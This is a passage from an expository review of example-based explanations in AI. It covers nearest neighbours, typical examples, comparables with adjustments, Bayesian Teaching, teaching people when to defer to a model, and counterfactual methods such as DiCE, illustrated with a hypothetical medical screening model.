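On average, people neither accepted nor rejected the wrong Kannada labels, and they spent no longer on them than on the wrong labels for familiar digits. They knew what a numeral should look like but not how much a handwritten one could vary before it became a different numeral. In both scripts, they rated the neighbours as more helpful when the label was correct, which is when they needed help least. Ford and Keane suspect these ratings partly reflect how easy the judgement was.

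Ford and Keane also conclude that the neighbours did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script, but the experiment can't show this, because everybody saw neighbours and might have done worse or better without them. The results show that error detection depends heavily on knowledge of the subject, and that the neighbours did not replace that knowledge. A general practitioner looking at an unfamiliar type of scan may have much the same difficulty as the English speakers had with Kannada.

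### Typical examples instead of near ones

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) is an attempt to help such people by choosing examples that are typical of the predicted label, even if they are less like the new image. The method first builds a prototype P for each label, in which every pixel is the median of that pixel across the label's training images. It then looks for the regions of the image that matter most, combining LIME with a second technique that measures how much each region adds to the model's confidence. Finally, it ranks each candidate image N by

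the sum over the important regions of ‖M ⊙ (N − P)‖²,

where the mask M keeps one region and blanks out the rest. The user sees the three candidates with the lowest totals.

The new image does not appear in this formula. If the ranking covers all training images with the predicted label, according to one description of the method, any two images with the same predicted label get the same three examples, which are then effectively prototypes for that label.

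In the experiment, 98 native English speakers judged 36 labels for Kannada numerals, half of them wrong. One group saw typical examples and the other saw ordinary neighbours from a twin system.

| | Typical examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels, out of 5 | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Average rating of correct labels, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Labels judged correctly | 70% | 65% |
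| Seconds per image | 12.9 | 15.7 |

Typical examples made wrong labels look more wrong without making people doubt correct ones, and people decided faster. Trust, satisfaction and perceived helpfulness did not clearly differ. The improvement probably came about because a mislabelled image looks out of place beside three clear examples of the digit on the label. A nearest neighbour is chosen because it resembles the image, so it may itself be an unusual example of that digit.

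This advantage may not carry over to the screening model. People can see that a misread numeral doesn't match the label the model gave it, but a healthy woman with a marker of 62 looks much like a typical flagged patient, which is why the model flagged her. Seeing three typical flagged patients would give her doctor no reason to doubt the flag.

### Stating what the differences are worth

A similar case always differs from the new one in some way, and the doctor has to guess how much each difference matters. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, warn that the user may not see how a case is relevant. Zhang and colleagues address this with a method from property valuers, who start from the price of a comparable house and adjust it for each difference.

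In one example, the comparable house is worth $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet, to match the house in question, lowers the price by $76,800. Improving its condition by one grade adds $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to the city centre adds $44,800, giving an estimate of about $570,700. The adjustments follow the AI model's own predictions, changing one feature at a time. The $44,800 increase is surprisingly large for a move of a twentieth of a mile. If it reflects the model faithfully, the user has found odd behaviour that they would have missed had they seen only the comparable house and its price.

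The same approach would help with the three patients in the logistic regression example. Changing the 78-year-old's age to 58 leaves the model's probability of illness at 12%. Raising her marker from 38 to 62 increases the probability to 88%. The doctor can then see that the model uses the marker rather than age, without having to work it out from the records.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 330 people, who estimated house prices or salaries by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Some saw only the comparables. Others also saw a regression line fitted to the comparables, a single linear adjustment for each feature, or the step-by-step adjustments. Every participant had trials with one, two, three and four comparables. People with the step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other groups.

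People's errors fell when they saw two comparables instead of one, stayed low with three, and rose again with four. The fourth comparable did add useful information, since a computer combining the comparables by formula generally made better estimates as their number increased up to eight. This is more direct evidence of an attention budget for records than the experiments with single images or sets of rules provide. However, the records were short, with six features each, and people were estimating the true value, not predicting the model's output.

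Interviews with 25 students produced similar findings. Participants who saw comparables alone sometimes relied on the closest one or two and ignored the rest. Several found the step-by-step display overwhelming, and some kept the steps hidden but were glad to have them available. The team also interviewed five property professionals, one of whom objected that the imaginary houses between the real ones have no market price. Similarly, in medicine, an imaginary patient halfway between two real ones would have a model output but no biopsy result.

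### Feeling helped

Similar cases can improve people's ratings of an explanation without clearly improving their predictions of the AI's output. Adhikari and colleagues asked people to imagine buying a house and having an AI that estimated its value as high or low. The 86 participants who passed the attention checks saw the AI's estimates with no explanation, with a chart of feature importance, with similar houses, or with both. They rated each kind of explanation, then predicted the AI's estimate for a house similar to the one they had just seen.

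| Explanation | "I understand how the prediction was made" (out of 5) | "More confident about my decision" (out of 5) | Prediction test (apparently out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 3.68 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 3.98 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 3.98 | 8.56 |

Showing similar houses clearly improved the ratings, but the improvement in test scores over no explanation was not statistically significant. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too simple, since people scored well without any explanation and had little room to improve. The feature importance chart had a more troubling result, because people felt they understood more with it than with no explanation, yet predicted worse.

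Showing both explanations did not significantly improve the ratings or the test scores compared with showing similar houses alone. The combined display had a chart and two tables, each with five houses and five features, for a total of 50 table entries per prediction. Some participants liked the detail, but others felt overwhelmed and looked at one part while ignoring the other. Some disliked the amount of information even when they saw the tables alone. A hospital that adds a second explanation to its screen may therefore only divide users' attention between the two.

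### Persuasion when the model is wrong

Part of the persuasive effect may come from retrieving neighbours only from the predicted class, as the twin system described in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* does. If the network classifies an 8 as a 3, the user sees the 3s that look most like that 8, and no other 8s. Every wrong label therefore comes with three images that seem to support it. The tables of similar houses in LEAFAGE, by contrast, include both classes.

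Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, found that neighbours can also affect people's own judgements of a photograph. Their 149 participants looked at three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they said whether it was about baseball and predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball, then learned the classifier's answer. In half of the conditions, the second and third blocks also showed each photograph's four nearest neighbours, measured by the classifier's internal features. The team deliberately chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class.

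In the last block, people shown neighbours correctly predicted the classifier's label for 14.3 of the 20 photographs on average, compared with 12.8 for people without them. This is evidence for showing neighbours, but it is weaker than it seems, because the classifier was right about 14 of the photographs. A person who recognised every photograph and assumed the classifier did too would have scored 14.

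Meanwhile, the participants' own answers got worse once they saw the neighbours. Their accuracy in recognising the photographs fell from 98.9% to 92.4% and 93.4%, while the group without neighbours stayed at about 98% in every block. Some of them may have confused the two questions, which they answered one after the other. If not, the classifier's measure of similarity had changed how they saw an ordinary sports photograph. Neighbours would probably influence a doctor judging an ambiguous scan more easily.

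Some evidence does favour showing similar cases. In the hotel review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who saw two similar reviews judged deception more accurately. People in Kenny's study still recognised wrong labels as errors, and in the Kannada experiment, choosing typical examples instead made errors easier to spot. The objection therefore seems right about neighbours drawn only from the predicted class, but weaker for similar cases in general. None of the experiments with digits asked people to act on a label, so they measured changes of opinion but not any resulting harm.

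In medicine, showing the biopsy results of similar past patients can counter this persuasive effect, but it can also mislead. If the three nearest flagged patients were no more likely to be ill than flagged patients in general, there is a 64% chance all three were healthy. A doctor whose patient is ill would then see three false alarms beside a correct flag, and might decide against the biopsy.

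## Choosing examples by modelling what the person will infer

Showing the doctor three healthy neighbours beside a correct flag could mislead her, even though all three records were accurate and close to her patient's. The mistake would be in her inference, which measures of typicality and closeness ignore. Some researchers therefore make an assumption about how she learns, predict what she would infer from each possible set of cases, and show her the set that should give her the most accurate understanding of the model.

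This approach comes from research on teaching. As *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) explains, Shafto and colleagues described teachers as choosing examples to maximise the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis, not to reflect how the data are distributed. Human teachers consider both how representative and how diverse their examples are, but researchers still don't know how they balance the two.

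### Two records and a threshold

A teaching set is a small set of examples chosen so that a learner who sees it will infer a given rule or model. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, look for the smallest set that brings the learner's error below a chosen level. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, instead fix the number of examples and look for the set that reduces the expected error most. Fixing the number of examples suits a reader with limited attention.

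The choice of examples can matter even for a threshold on a single feature. Suppose the model flags everyone with a blood marker above 50. A doctor who doesn't know this assumes the cut-off is halfway between the highest unflagged reading and the lowest flagged reading she has seen. Eight past patients have readings of 12, 23, 31 and 44 (not flagged) and 53, 69, 78 and 90 (flagged). If she sees all eight, she puts the cut-off at 48.5, but if she sees only the patients at 31 and 69, she puts it at exactly 50.

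Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018) proved in *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. Such a learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when she sees n random cases, but in proportion to 1/n² when a teacher shows her only the two of those cases that lie most symmetrically around the true cut-off. With readings spread evenly from 0 to 100, a hundred random patients would leave the doctor about half a point off on average, while the best pair among them would leave her about 0.005 points off. She doesn't need that much precision, but she would get it by reading two records instead of a hundred.

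The software needs the cut-off to find this pair, so it could just show her the cut-off. Examples become useful when nobody can state the model's rule in a form she could apply. Even then, the software can run the model on any record to find which of her possible beliefs would lead her to wrong predictions.

### Bayesian Teaching

The threshold learner always draws the same conclusion from the same cases. Real readers are less certain, and Bayesian Teaching represents their uncertainty with probabilities. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the formula

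P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′).

Here Θ is what the reader should come to believe about the model, and x is a set of examples. P_L(Θ | x) is how strongly the reader would believe Θ after seeing x, according to an assumed model of how she learns. P(x) is the designer's preference for some sets over others, and the sum runs over all candidate sets x′. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to how strongly the reader would believe Θ after seeing it, multiplied by the designer's preference for that set.

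Suppose the model flags exactly those patients whose blood went to the specialist clinic's laboratory. The doctor has three rules in mind and thinks the laboratory the least likely of them. She also expects the correct rule to predict the model's output only 90% of the time, so a record that contradicts a rule doesn't eliminate it. The software can show her one of two pairs:

- The typical pair contains a flagged 66-year-old with a marker of 71 from the specialist laboratory, and an unflagged 40-year-old with a marker of 20 from another laboratory.
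- The contrasting pair contains the same 66-year-old, and an unflagged patient whose record differs only in the laboratory.

| Rule | Belief before | After the typical pair | After the contrasting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags markers above 50 | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| Flags people over 60 | 30% | 30% | 17% |
| Flags the specialist laboratory | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The typical pair leaves her beliefs unchanged because all three rules correctly predict both outputs. In the contrasting pair, the second record contradicts the first two rules. The laboratory rule scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 out of a total of 0.162 for all three rules, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the designer has no preference between the pairs, the formula selects the contrasting one with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or five times in six. A designer who always wants the best set can choose the one with the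 highest value.

A third record, of another unflagged patient over 60 with a high marker from a different laboratory, would raise her belief in the correct rule to 90%. Whether it is worth her attention depends on P(x). If the designer gives sets of three half the weight of pairs, the larger set scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, below the contrasting pair's 0.5. The designer can also limit the demand on her attention directly by excluding long sets from the candidates.

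Yang and colleagues argue that every explanation method assumes some learner, whether or not its designers say so. For example, they treat MMD-critic as a form of Bayesian Teaching whose target is the data distribution.

### Predicting an image classifier

The doctor's initial 60% for the marker comes from medicine, not from the model. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* tested whether examples can move people away from such starting beliefs. Participants saw a photograph and two categories and predicted, without feedback, which category a neural network would choose. In one item, the options were barn and flagpole, and the network had labelled a photograph of a barn as a flagpole.

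The software selected examples with a simulated learner, a copy of the network with a different final layer that could learn from a few images. An example counted as helpful if it led this learner to the network's label. The team also applied the theory to single pixels, which highlighted the parts of a photograph that mattered most.

The study had 631 participants in 15 conditions. The conditions varied the category labels (real names or A and B), the examples (none, helpful or randomly chosen) and the highlighting (none or one of two styles). People with examples saw four, two from each category. The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the category names and 66 who also saw helpful examples and highlighting.

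| Share of the network's labels that people predicted | No explanation | Examples and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| When the network was right (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the network was wrong (specificity) | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Sensitivity and specificity here depend on whether the network was right, whereas for the screening model they depended on whether it raised a flag. Without an explanation, people mostly predicted the answer they would have given themselves (belief projection). They did this more on familiar categories, where they predicted the network's correct labels better and its mistakes worse.

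The overall gain depends on how often the network is wrong, and it was wrong on two-thirds of these photographs. If people's accuracy on right and wrong labels stayed the same for a network that was right 95% of the time, explanations would lower their overall score from about 83% to 77%. Explanations would make no overall difference for a network that was right 64% of the time. They might still be useful to somebody looking for mistakes, although even with explanations people predicted fewer than half of the wrong labels, which is worse than guessing.

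The examples also contributed little to the gain in specificity. Across all conditions, highlighting made people's predictions more accurate when the network was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Showing examples had no clear effect in either case. Helpful examples led to better predictions than random ones when the network was right, but not clearly when it was wrong. Likewise, the simulated learner's performance predicted people's performance only when the network's label was correct.

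Examples helped people most when the model's label was correct and the category was unfamiliar, probably because they showed what the category looked like. They might therefore help a general practitioner follow a model's correct readings of an unfamiliar kind of scan. The experiment gives much less reason to expect examples to reveal a model's hidden dependence on the laboratory, because doctors are already familiar with blood markers and the dependence would show up mainly where the model is wrong.

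### Teaching people when to defer

A doctor can work well with a model if she knows which patients to leave to it and which to judge herself, even if she can't predict each of its outputs. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, choose examples to teach this. They assume that a person starts with a habit, such as deferring when unsure, and that each example adds a lesson, either "defer" or "decide yourself", which applies to new cases that are similar enough to the example. When several lessons apply, the person is assumed to follow a vote weighted by similarity, and to fall back on the original habit when none applies.

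The algorithm needs past cases with known outcomes and an estimate of how often the person errs on them. It then proceeds greedily.

1. Mark each case "defer" if the AI is expected to do at least as well as the person, and "decide yourself" otherwise.
2. For each case and each possible radius, calculate how much the simulated person's total error would fall after learning that lesson.
3. Discard any radius within which too many cases call for the opposite decision.
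4. Add the case and radius that reduce the error most, and repeat until the set is full.

If step 3 allows no opposite cases, the algorithm has the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME, applied here to the reduction in error. The guarantee covers only people who learn in the assumed way and never apply a lesson to cases where it doesn't hold.

Mozannar and colleagues first taught a simulated person who recognised six of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed on the rest. Without teaching, this person and an image classifier together were right 91.0% of the time.

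| Examples shown | Chosen for the learner | Chosen by k-medoids |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.3% | 94.6% |
| 8 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| 14 | 96.5% | 96.5% |

Modelling the learner helped most with four examples and made no difference with 14, so it may be most useful for readers with the least attention. But this learner followed the assumptions exactly.

The team then had people answer questions about Wikipedia passages or press a button to let a simulated AI answer. The questions fell into 11 topics, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 worked through nine chosen examples. After each, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the most important words from similar questions, and they wrote down a lesson. A second group of 50 saw 18 examples chosen with LIME and also wrote lessons, but had no contrasting examples or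 descriptions of similar questions. A third group of 50 had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The taught groups couldn't see it during the test.

The scores below measure how well the words of an answer match the correct one, out of 100. The AI alone scored 46.7.

| | Chosen examples | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
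| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| People who wrote the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |

People taught with the chosen examples were better at judging when to answer for themselves, but they deferred to wrong answers more often than the untaught group, who could see those answers. The two groups did about equally well overall. Within the taught group, people who had written the right lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the others. This difference doesn't prove that the lessons helped, because careful people may have done better at both tasks.

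The comparison with LIME has a similar weakness. The groups differed in both their examples and the help that came with them, so the contrasting examples could account for much of the advantage. The lessons about the simulated AI were also unusually easy to state ("good at soccer, bad at music"). The team had examined a leading real model and found only a few small regions where it tended to fail. A doctor may likewise find that the screening model's mistakes don't fall into groups she could describe in a sentence.

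A later method in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) searches for regions of cases where people should change how much they rely on the AI. It adds a region only if the gain exceeds a set minimum, and stops at a maximum number of regions. The minimum gain could account for the attention each added region takes, much like Bien and Tibshirani's penalty for each added prototype.

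Even perfect examples can help only when either the person or the AI is right and the other is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items they tested. Combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI's confidence did little to identify the items on which people should overrule it, because it was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Examples would have to show people something about the AI's errors that they couldn't learn from its confidence, and on these tasks could raise accuracy by at most about nine percentage points over the AI alone.

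### Adapting the examples to expertise

So far, everybody has received the same set of examples. A pathologist and a hospital manager probably start with different beliefs about the screening model, and *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing different examples for each. I-CEE first finds the visual concepts that an image classifier uses, such as colour and shape. The user then labels some images, and the software uses the labels to estimate how well the user applies each concept and builds a simulated user from these estimates.

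Each example is an image with the classifier's label and highlighting. The method picks the images whose highlighting most lowers the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's label. Rong and colleagues base this choice on the hypercorrection effect, the finding that people learn more from being corrected when they were confident in their mistake.

They tested the method on 100 people. Half saw 20 examples chosen by I-CEE, and the other half saw 20 chosen by Bayesian Teaching. The images showed either four similar species of seabird or four traffic signs. Participants then predicted the classifier's label for 15 new images.

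On the traffic signs, I-CEE improved predictions by 11.5%, which was statistically significant. On the birds, the two groups did about equally well overall. The I-CEE group did better on the six test birds that the classifier had mislabelled, predicting 46.3% of its labels compared with 40.3%, but six images are too few to conclude much. People felt they understood the classifier better with I-CEE on the signs, but there was no clear difference on the birds.

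However, the experiment didn't test adapting the examples to each person. Before seeing the examples, participants studied the four kinds of bird or sign as if there were only two, and wrote down how to tell the two apart. This was meant to make them all think like one simulated user, for whom the software had already chosen the examples. Nobody saw randomly chosen examples for comparison, so it is unclear how much either method taught.

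Real adaptation also takes attention before the first example appears, because the user has to label images so that the software can estimate their expertise. A doctor who will look at only six records can't label 30 others first. Rong and colleagues leave the question of how few labels would be enough to future work.

### When the assumed learner is wrong

All these methods depend on a correct model of the learner. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate one will produce unreliable and confusing explanations. The threshold example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second, more cautious reader expects a flag only for readings at least as high as the lowest flagged one she has seen.

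| Records shown | Cut-off for a reader who takes the midpoint | Cut-off for the cautious reader |
|---|---|---|
| 31 and 69 | 50 | 69 |
| 44 and 53 | 48.5 | 53 |

The pair of examples that is perfect for one reader leaves the other reader off by 19 points. She would predict no flag for a patient at 62, but the model flags that patient.

A reader can also never consider the correct rule. Imagine a doctor who never looks at the laboratory field. Like the doctor in the Bayesian Teaching example, she gives the marker rule 60% and the age rule 30%, but she gives the remaining 10% to the idea that the model flags people by tossing a coin. The three records that would make the other doctor 90% sure of the laboratory rule would make her 61% sure of the coin toss, because they look identical to her except for the flag. She has reasoned sensibly from accurate records and still concluded that a regular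 model is random. Highlighting the laboratory code would probably help her more than a fourth record.

Rong and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two users, one who sorted objects only by colour and one who sorted them only by shape. The colour user learned to predict the classifier well from examples chosen for colour users, but poorly from those chosen for shape users.

Mac Aodha and colleagues provide evidence from people who learned to recognise real categories rather than to predict a model. Their method for selecting examples would work the same way with a model's labels. It assumes that learners hold one rule at a time and tend to abandon it when an example contradicts it. A neural network supplied the possible rules and the measure of similarity between images. About 40 people per condition saw 20 teaching images and then classified 20 new ones.

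| | Random images | Random images with highlighting | Chosen images with highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 46.4% |

The chosen images worked well for retinal scans, but for Chinese characters they did worse than random images with the same kind of highlighting. The fourth chosen image was an odd version of the character people had just seen, and most of them got it wrong. Everyone shown the chosen images saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected them all, whereas each person shown random images saw a different sequence.

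The team then asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance and built a new measure of similarity from their answers. Images chosen with this measure raised the score to 65.4%, the best result for the characters. The researchers had also begun to rate by hand how easy the highlighting was to understand, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the failure and the recovery suggest that software should measure similarity as the reader sees it, even when explaining a model that measures it differently.

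### Which errors do most harm

Errors about a learner's starting beliefs do limited damage, but errors about the learning rate, which is how strongly the learner reacts to a contradiction, can do far more. Devidze and colleagues proved that if the teacher's estimate of each starting belief is within 20% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the level the teacher aimed for. In some problems, errors about the learning rate leave the learner wrong at least half the time.

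The doctor's three records show the same difference. The software predicts that she will end up 90% sure of the laboratory rule. If she had started with half the assumed belief in that rule, 5% instead of 10%, she would still reach 81%. But if she is slow to change her mind, so that a record contradicting a rule makes it seem half as plausible to her instead of one-ninth as plausible, she would reach only 31%, and the software would stop teaching her too early. Devidze and colleagues also found that stopping at the wrong time was the main cause of failure in their experiments.

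Mozannar and colleagues tested their own algorithm under wrong assumptions, again with simulated people. They measured how much less accurate a person was after 30 examples than one who always made the best choice about deferring. This gap was 6.4 percentage points when the algorithm had full information, and only 6.9 when it had no information about the person's old habit. The gap grew to 9.7 points when the person applied lessons too broadly or too narrowly, and to 13.5 when the algorithm had no information about where the person tended to err. Without any teaching, it was 16.7 points. In the study with real people, the algorithm had no information about their habits or where they tended to err, so the nine examples they saw may have been well short of the best.

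### Adaptive and robust teaching

One remedy is to watch the learner and adjust. Devidze and colleagues suggest that the teacher should decide when to stop by observing the learner's progress rather than predicting it. They caution that methods for inferring a learner's whole way of learning during the lesson are mostly theoretical and may need more observations than a real lesson can provide.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) uses a simple version of adaptive teaching to study language models as teachers. The teacher sees the route a learner takes through a network of paths, then picks one path to teach. An ideal teacher infers from the route which paths the learner already knows. Alternatives in the study include teachers that follow rules of thumb and others that ignore the learner and treat the network as a puzzle. Software that explains the screening model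 could draw a similar inference from the doctor's own predictions, and choose the next record to contradict the rule she seems to be using.

Another remedy is a robust set, one that works tolerably for several kinds of reader. In the threshold example, the pair at 44 and 53 lowers the midpoint reader's accuracy by 1.5 points but reduces the cautious reader's error from 19 points to 3. A designer could calculate the result of each candidate set for several plausible readers and choose the set whose worst result is best. This protects only the kinds of reader the designer thought of, which may not include the doctor who ignores the laboratory field.

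Language models might help to test a set of examples before people see it. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaced the human participants in an earlier experiment with 14 language models. The experiment compared three ways of teaching people to make predictions about blood alcohol. The results of 13 models correlated positively with the human results, and for 11 the correlation's uncertainty interval lay entirely above zero. But the human averages ranged only from 59.0% to 63.6%, and the experiment compared kinds of explanation, not which six records to show. A language model that reads every field would also not reveal the problem of the doctor who skips the laboratory code.

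Asking the doctor directly would be a better check. After the third record, the software could ask her whether the model would flag a 70-year-old with a high marker whose blood went to an ordinary laboratory. If she says yes, she needs another example, whatever the learner model predicted. The question takes about as much attention as reading one more record, so a budget of six leaves room for one or two questions.

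## Counterfactual examples, one or several

The software could also show the doctor what would happen if the blood had gone to another laboratory, instead of asking her. It can do this with a counterfactual example in which only the laboratory code is different. Many alterations usually change the output, so the software needs a way to choose which to show.

### The smallest change

Most methods for choosing one build on a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, which looks for a small change that gives the desired output. In the form that Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, give, the counterfactual is the record x′ that minimises

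(p(x′) − t)² + λ × d(x, x′).

Here p(x′) is the model's predicted probability, t is the target for that probability, and d is the sum of the changes in all features. The weight λ determines how much a large change counts against a record.

Suppose the screening model uses only the blood marker and weight loss:

score = marker + 5 × kilograms lost − 70.

The model flags everyone with a score above zero and estimates the probability of illness as 1/(1 + e^(−score/6)). The 58-year-old has a marker of 62 and has lost 4 kg, so her score is 12 and her probability is 88%.

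Points on the marker and kilograms need a common scale. A usual choice is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the feature's values from their own median. If this is 12 points for the marker and 2 kg for weight loss, lowering the score by one point adds 1/12 to the distance through the marker and 1/10 through weight loss. The best solution therefore changes only the marker. With a target probability of zero, λ determines how far:

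| λ | Marker in the best record | Probability of illness | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 | 17% | no |
| 0.3 | 46 | 34% | no |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | no |
| 0.6 | 62 | 88% | yes |

A small λ produces a larger change than necessary, because lowering the probability still improves the score after the flag is gone. If λ is too large, the best record is the patient's own, so there is no counterfactual. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) reduces the first problem by dropping the penalty once the probability is safely past the threshold.

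### Four criteria that conflict

Researchers judge counterfactuals mainly by four criteria. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it a different output, close if its distance from the original record is small, sparse if few features differ, and plausible if it could belong to a real case. The table applies the first three criteria to some candidates for the 58-year-old.

| Marker | Weight lost | Valid? | Sum of scaled changes | Straight-line distance | Features changed |
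|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4 kg | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 kg | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 54.9 | 3.0 kg | yes | 1.09 | **0.77** | 2 |
| 62 | 1.6 kg | yes | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1 |

The first record is closest but is still flagged. Among the valid records, the second is closest by the sum of the changes, while the third is closest by straight-line distance but changes both features. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) note in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* that sparsity and closeness often conflict in this way. The ranking also depends on the scale. If weight loss had a median absolute deviation of 3 kg instead of 2, the third record would be closer than the second even by the sum of the changes.

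A counterfactual's plausibility depends on the other patients. If nearly everyone with a marker above 60 has lost at least 3 kg, the last record describes a kind of patient the hospital rarely sees. Delaney and colleagues cite a study in which, for some kinds of data, 30% of the counterfactuals lay outside the range of realistic cases. Methods can prevent this by searching only where there are many real records, but the closest counterfactual may be much farther away, especially when few patients have the other output.

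### What one counterfactual leaves open

A valid counterfactual shows an output the model actually gives, whereas LIME's feature scores come from an approximation of the model. But a single counterfactual shows only one point across the decision boundary, in one direction.

If the doctor sees the record with a marker of 50, she learns that this reading would have removed the flag for a patient who has lost 4 kg, but not that the cut-off depends on weight loss. The cut-off is 30 for somebody who has lost 8 kg and 65 for somebody who has lost 1 kg. If she takes 50 as the general cut-off, she will wrongly expect no flag for the 31-year-old who has a marker of 22 and has lost 11 kg.

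Also seeing the record with a weight loss of 1.6 kg would correct her mistake. Two points determine a straight line, so someone who knew that the model was linear and that both records lay exactly on the boundary could work out the whole rule. A linear model with 20 features would require 20 such points, and no fixed number is enough for a boundary that can curve in any way.

### Choosing several with DiCE

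The software has to avoid showing the doctor several versions of the same change, such as markers of 50, 49 and 48. DiCE, the method that Mothilal and colleagues developed, chooses k counterfactuals together by minimising

average prediction loss + λ₁ × average distance from the patient − λ₂ × diversity.

One measure of the diversity of a set of counterfactuals is the determinant of the matrix of their pairwise similarities, 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between two counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

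In DiCE, the distance d is the average change per feature instead of the sum. The prediction loss is zero once the probability of illness falls to about 27%. The 58-year-old reaches that probability with a marker of 44 or a weight loss of 0.4 kg. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. With those values, two possible pairs compare as follows.

| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance | Diversity | Total to minimise |
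|---|---|---|---|
| Marker of 44, marker of 43 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Marker of 44, weight loss of 0.4 kg | 0.83 | 0.86 | **−0.45** |

DiCE ranks the second pair higher, even though it is slightly farther from the patient. It then makes the counterfactuals sparser by undoing small, unnecessary changes. Users can also hold features such as age constant or limit their range.

The number of counterfactuals, k, is an input, like the budget in SP-LIME. The formula averages loss and distance over the counterfactuals, so it doesn't penalize the attention that each additional one takes. Mothilal and colleagues suggest studying when having more counterfactuals to choose from becomes a burden.

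On four data sets about income, loans and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and different from one another, even in sets of ten. Methods without the diversity term produced more duplicates and invalid records. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the original cases.

### A simple learner in place of a reader

Mothilal and colleagues also estimated how much a person could learn about the model from the counterfactuals, using a simple machine learner instead of people. The learner stores the original record and its k counterfactuals, and gives each new record the label of the nearest stored one. They generated 1,000 random records within each of three distances of the original and compared the learner's labels with the model's.

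On the income data, with four counterfactuals and the smallest distance, the learner's F1 score for the counterfactual class was 0.44. LIME's approximation scored 0.19, although it used 5,000 samples. The learner improved quickly with more counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough. Diversity itself contributed little, since counterfactuals chosen without the diversity term worked about as well on most of the data sets.

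They describe the learner as a best case of how a person might extrapolate, and leave tests with people to future work, but it isn't clearly a best case. If the learner stores the patient's marker of 62 and a counterfactual with a marker of 50, it puts the cut-off halfway between them, at 56. A doctor who knows that 50 is the smallest change that removes the flag would put the cut-off at 50, which is correct for patients with the same weight loss.

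In other ways, the learner has an easier task than the doctor, since it has no limits on attention and no medical beliefs that might lead it to expect a different rule. Its score could overestimate or underestimate human understanding, so the score can't show that two counterfactuals are enough for people.

### Are several better than one?

Laugel and colleagues argue for showing several counterfactuals because designers usually don't know what a user needs. Designers who use a formula to weigh closeness against sparsity and plausibility are choosing for the user, whereas a varied set lets users choose for themselves. For a doctor, the better argument is that changes in different directions reveal more of the model's decision boundary.

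But several counterfactuals take more attention, and they can appear to contradict one another. Mothilal and colleagues give an example of a loan applicant who the model predicts will default. The table shows three of the eight features in the data.

| | Income | Years employed | Loan grade | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | $69,996 | 7 | D | default |
| Counterfactual 1 | $61,477 | 7 | B | repaid |
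| Counterfactual 2 | $83,280 | 10 | A | repaid |
| Counterfactual 3 | $69,798 | 10 | A | repaid |
| Counterfactual 4 | $130,572 | 10 | A | repaid |

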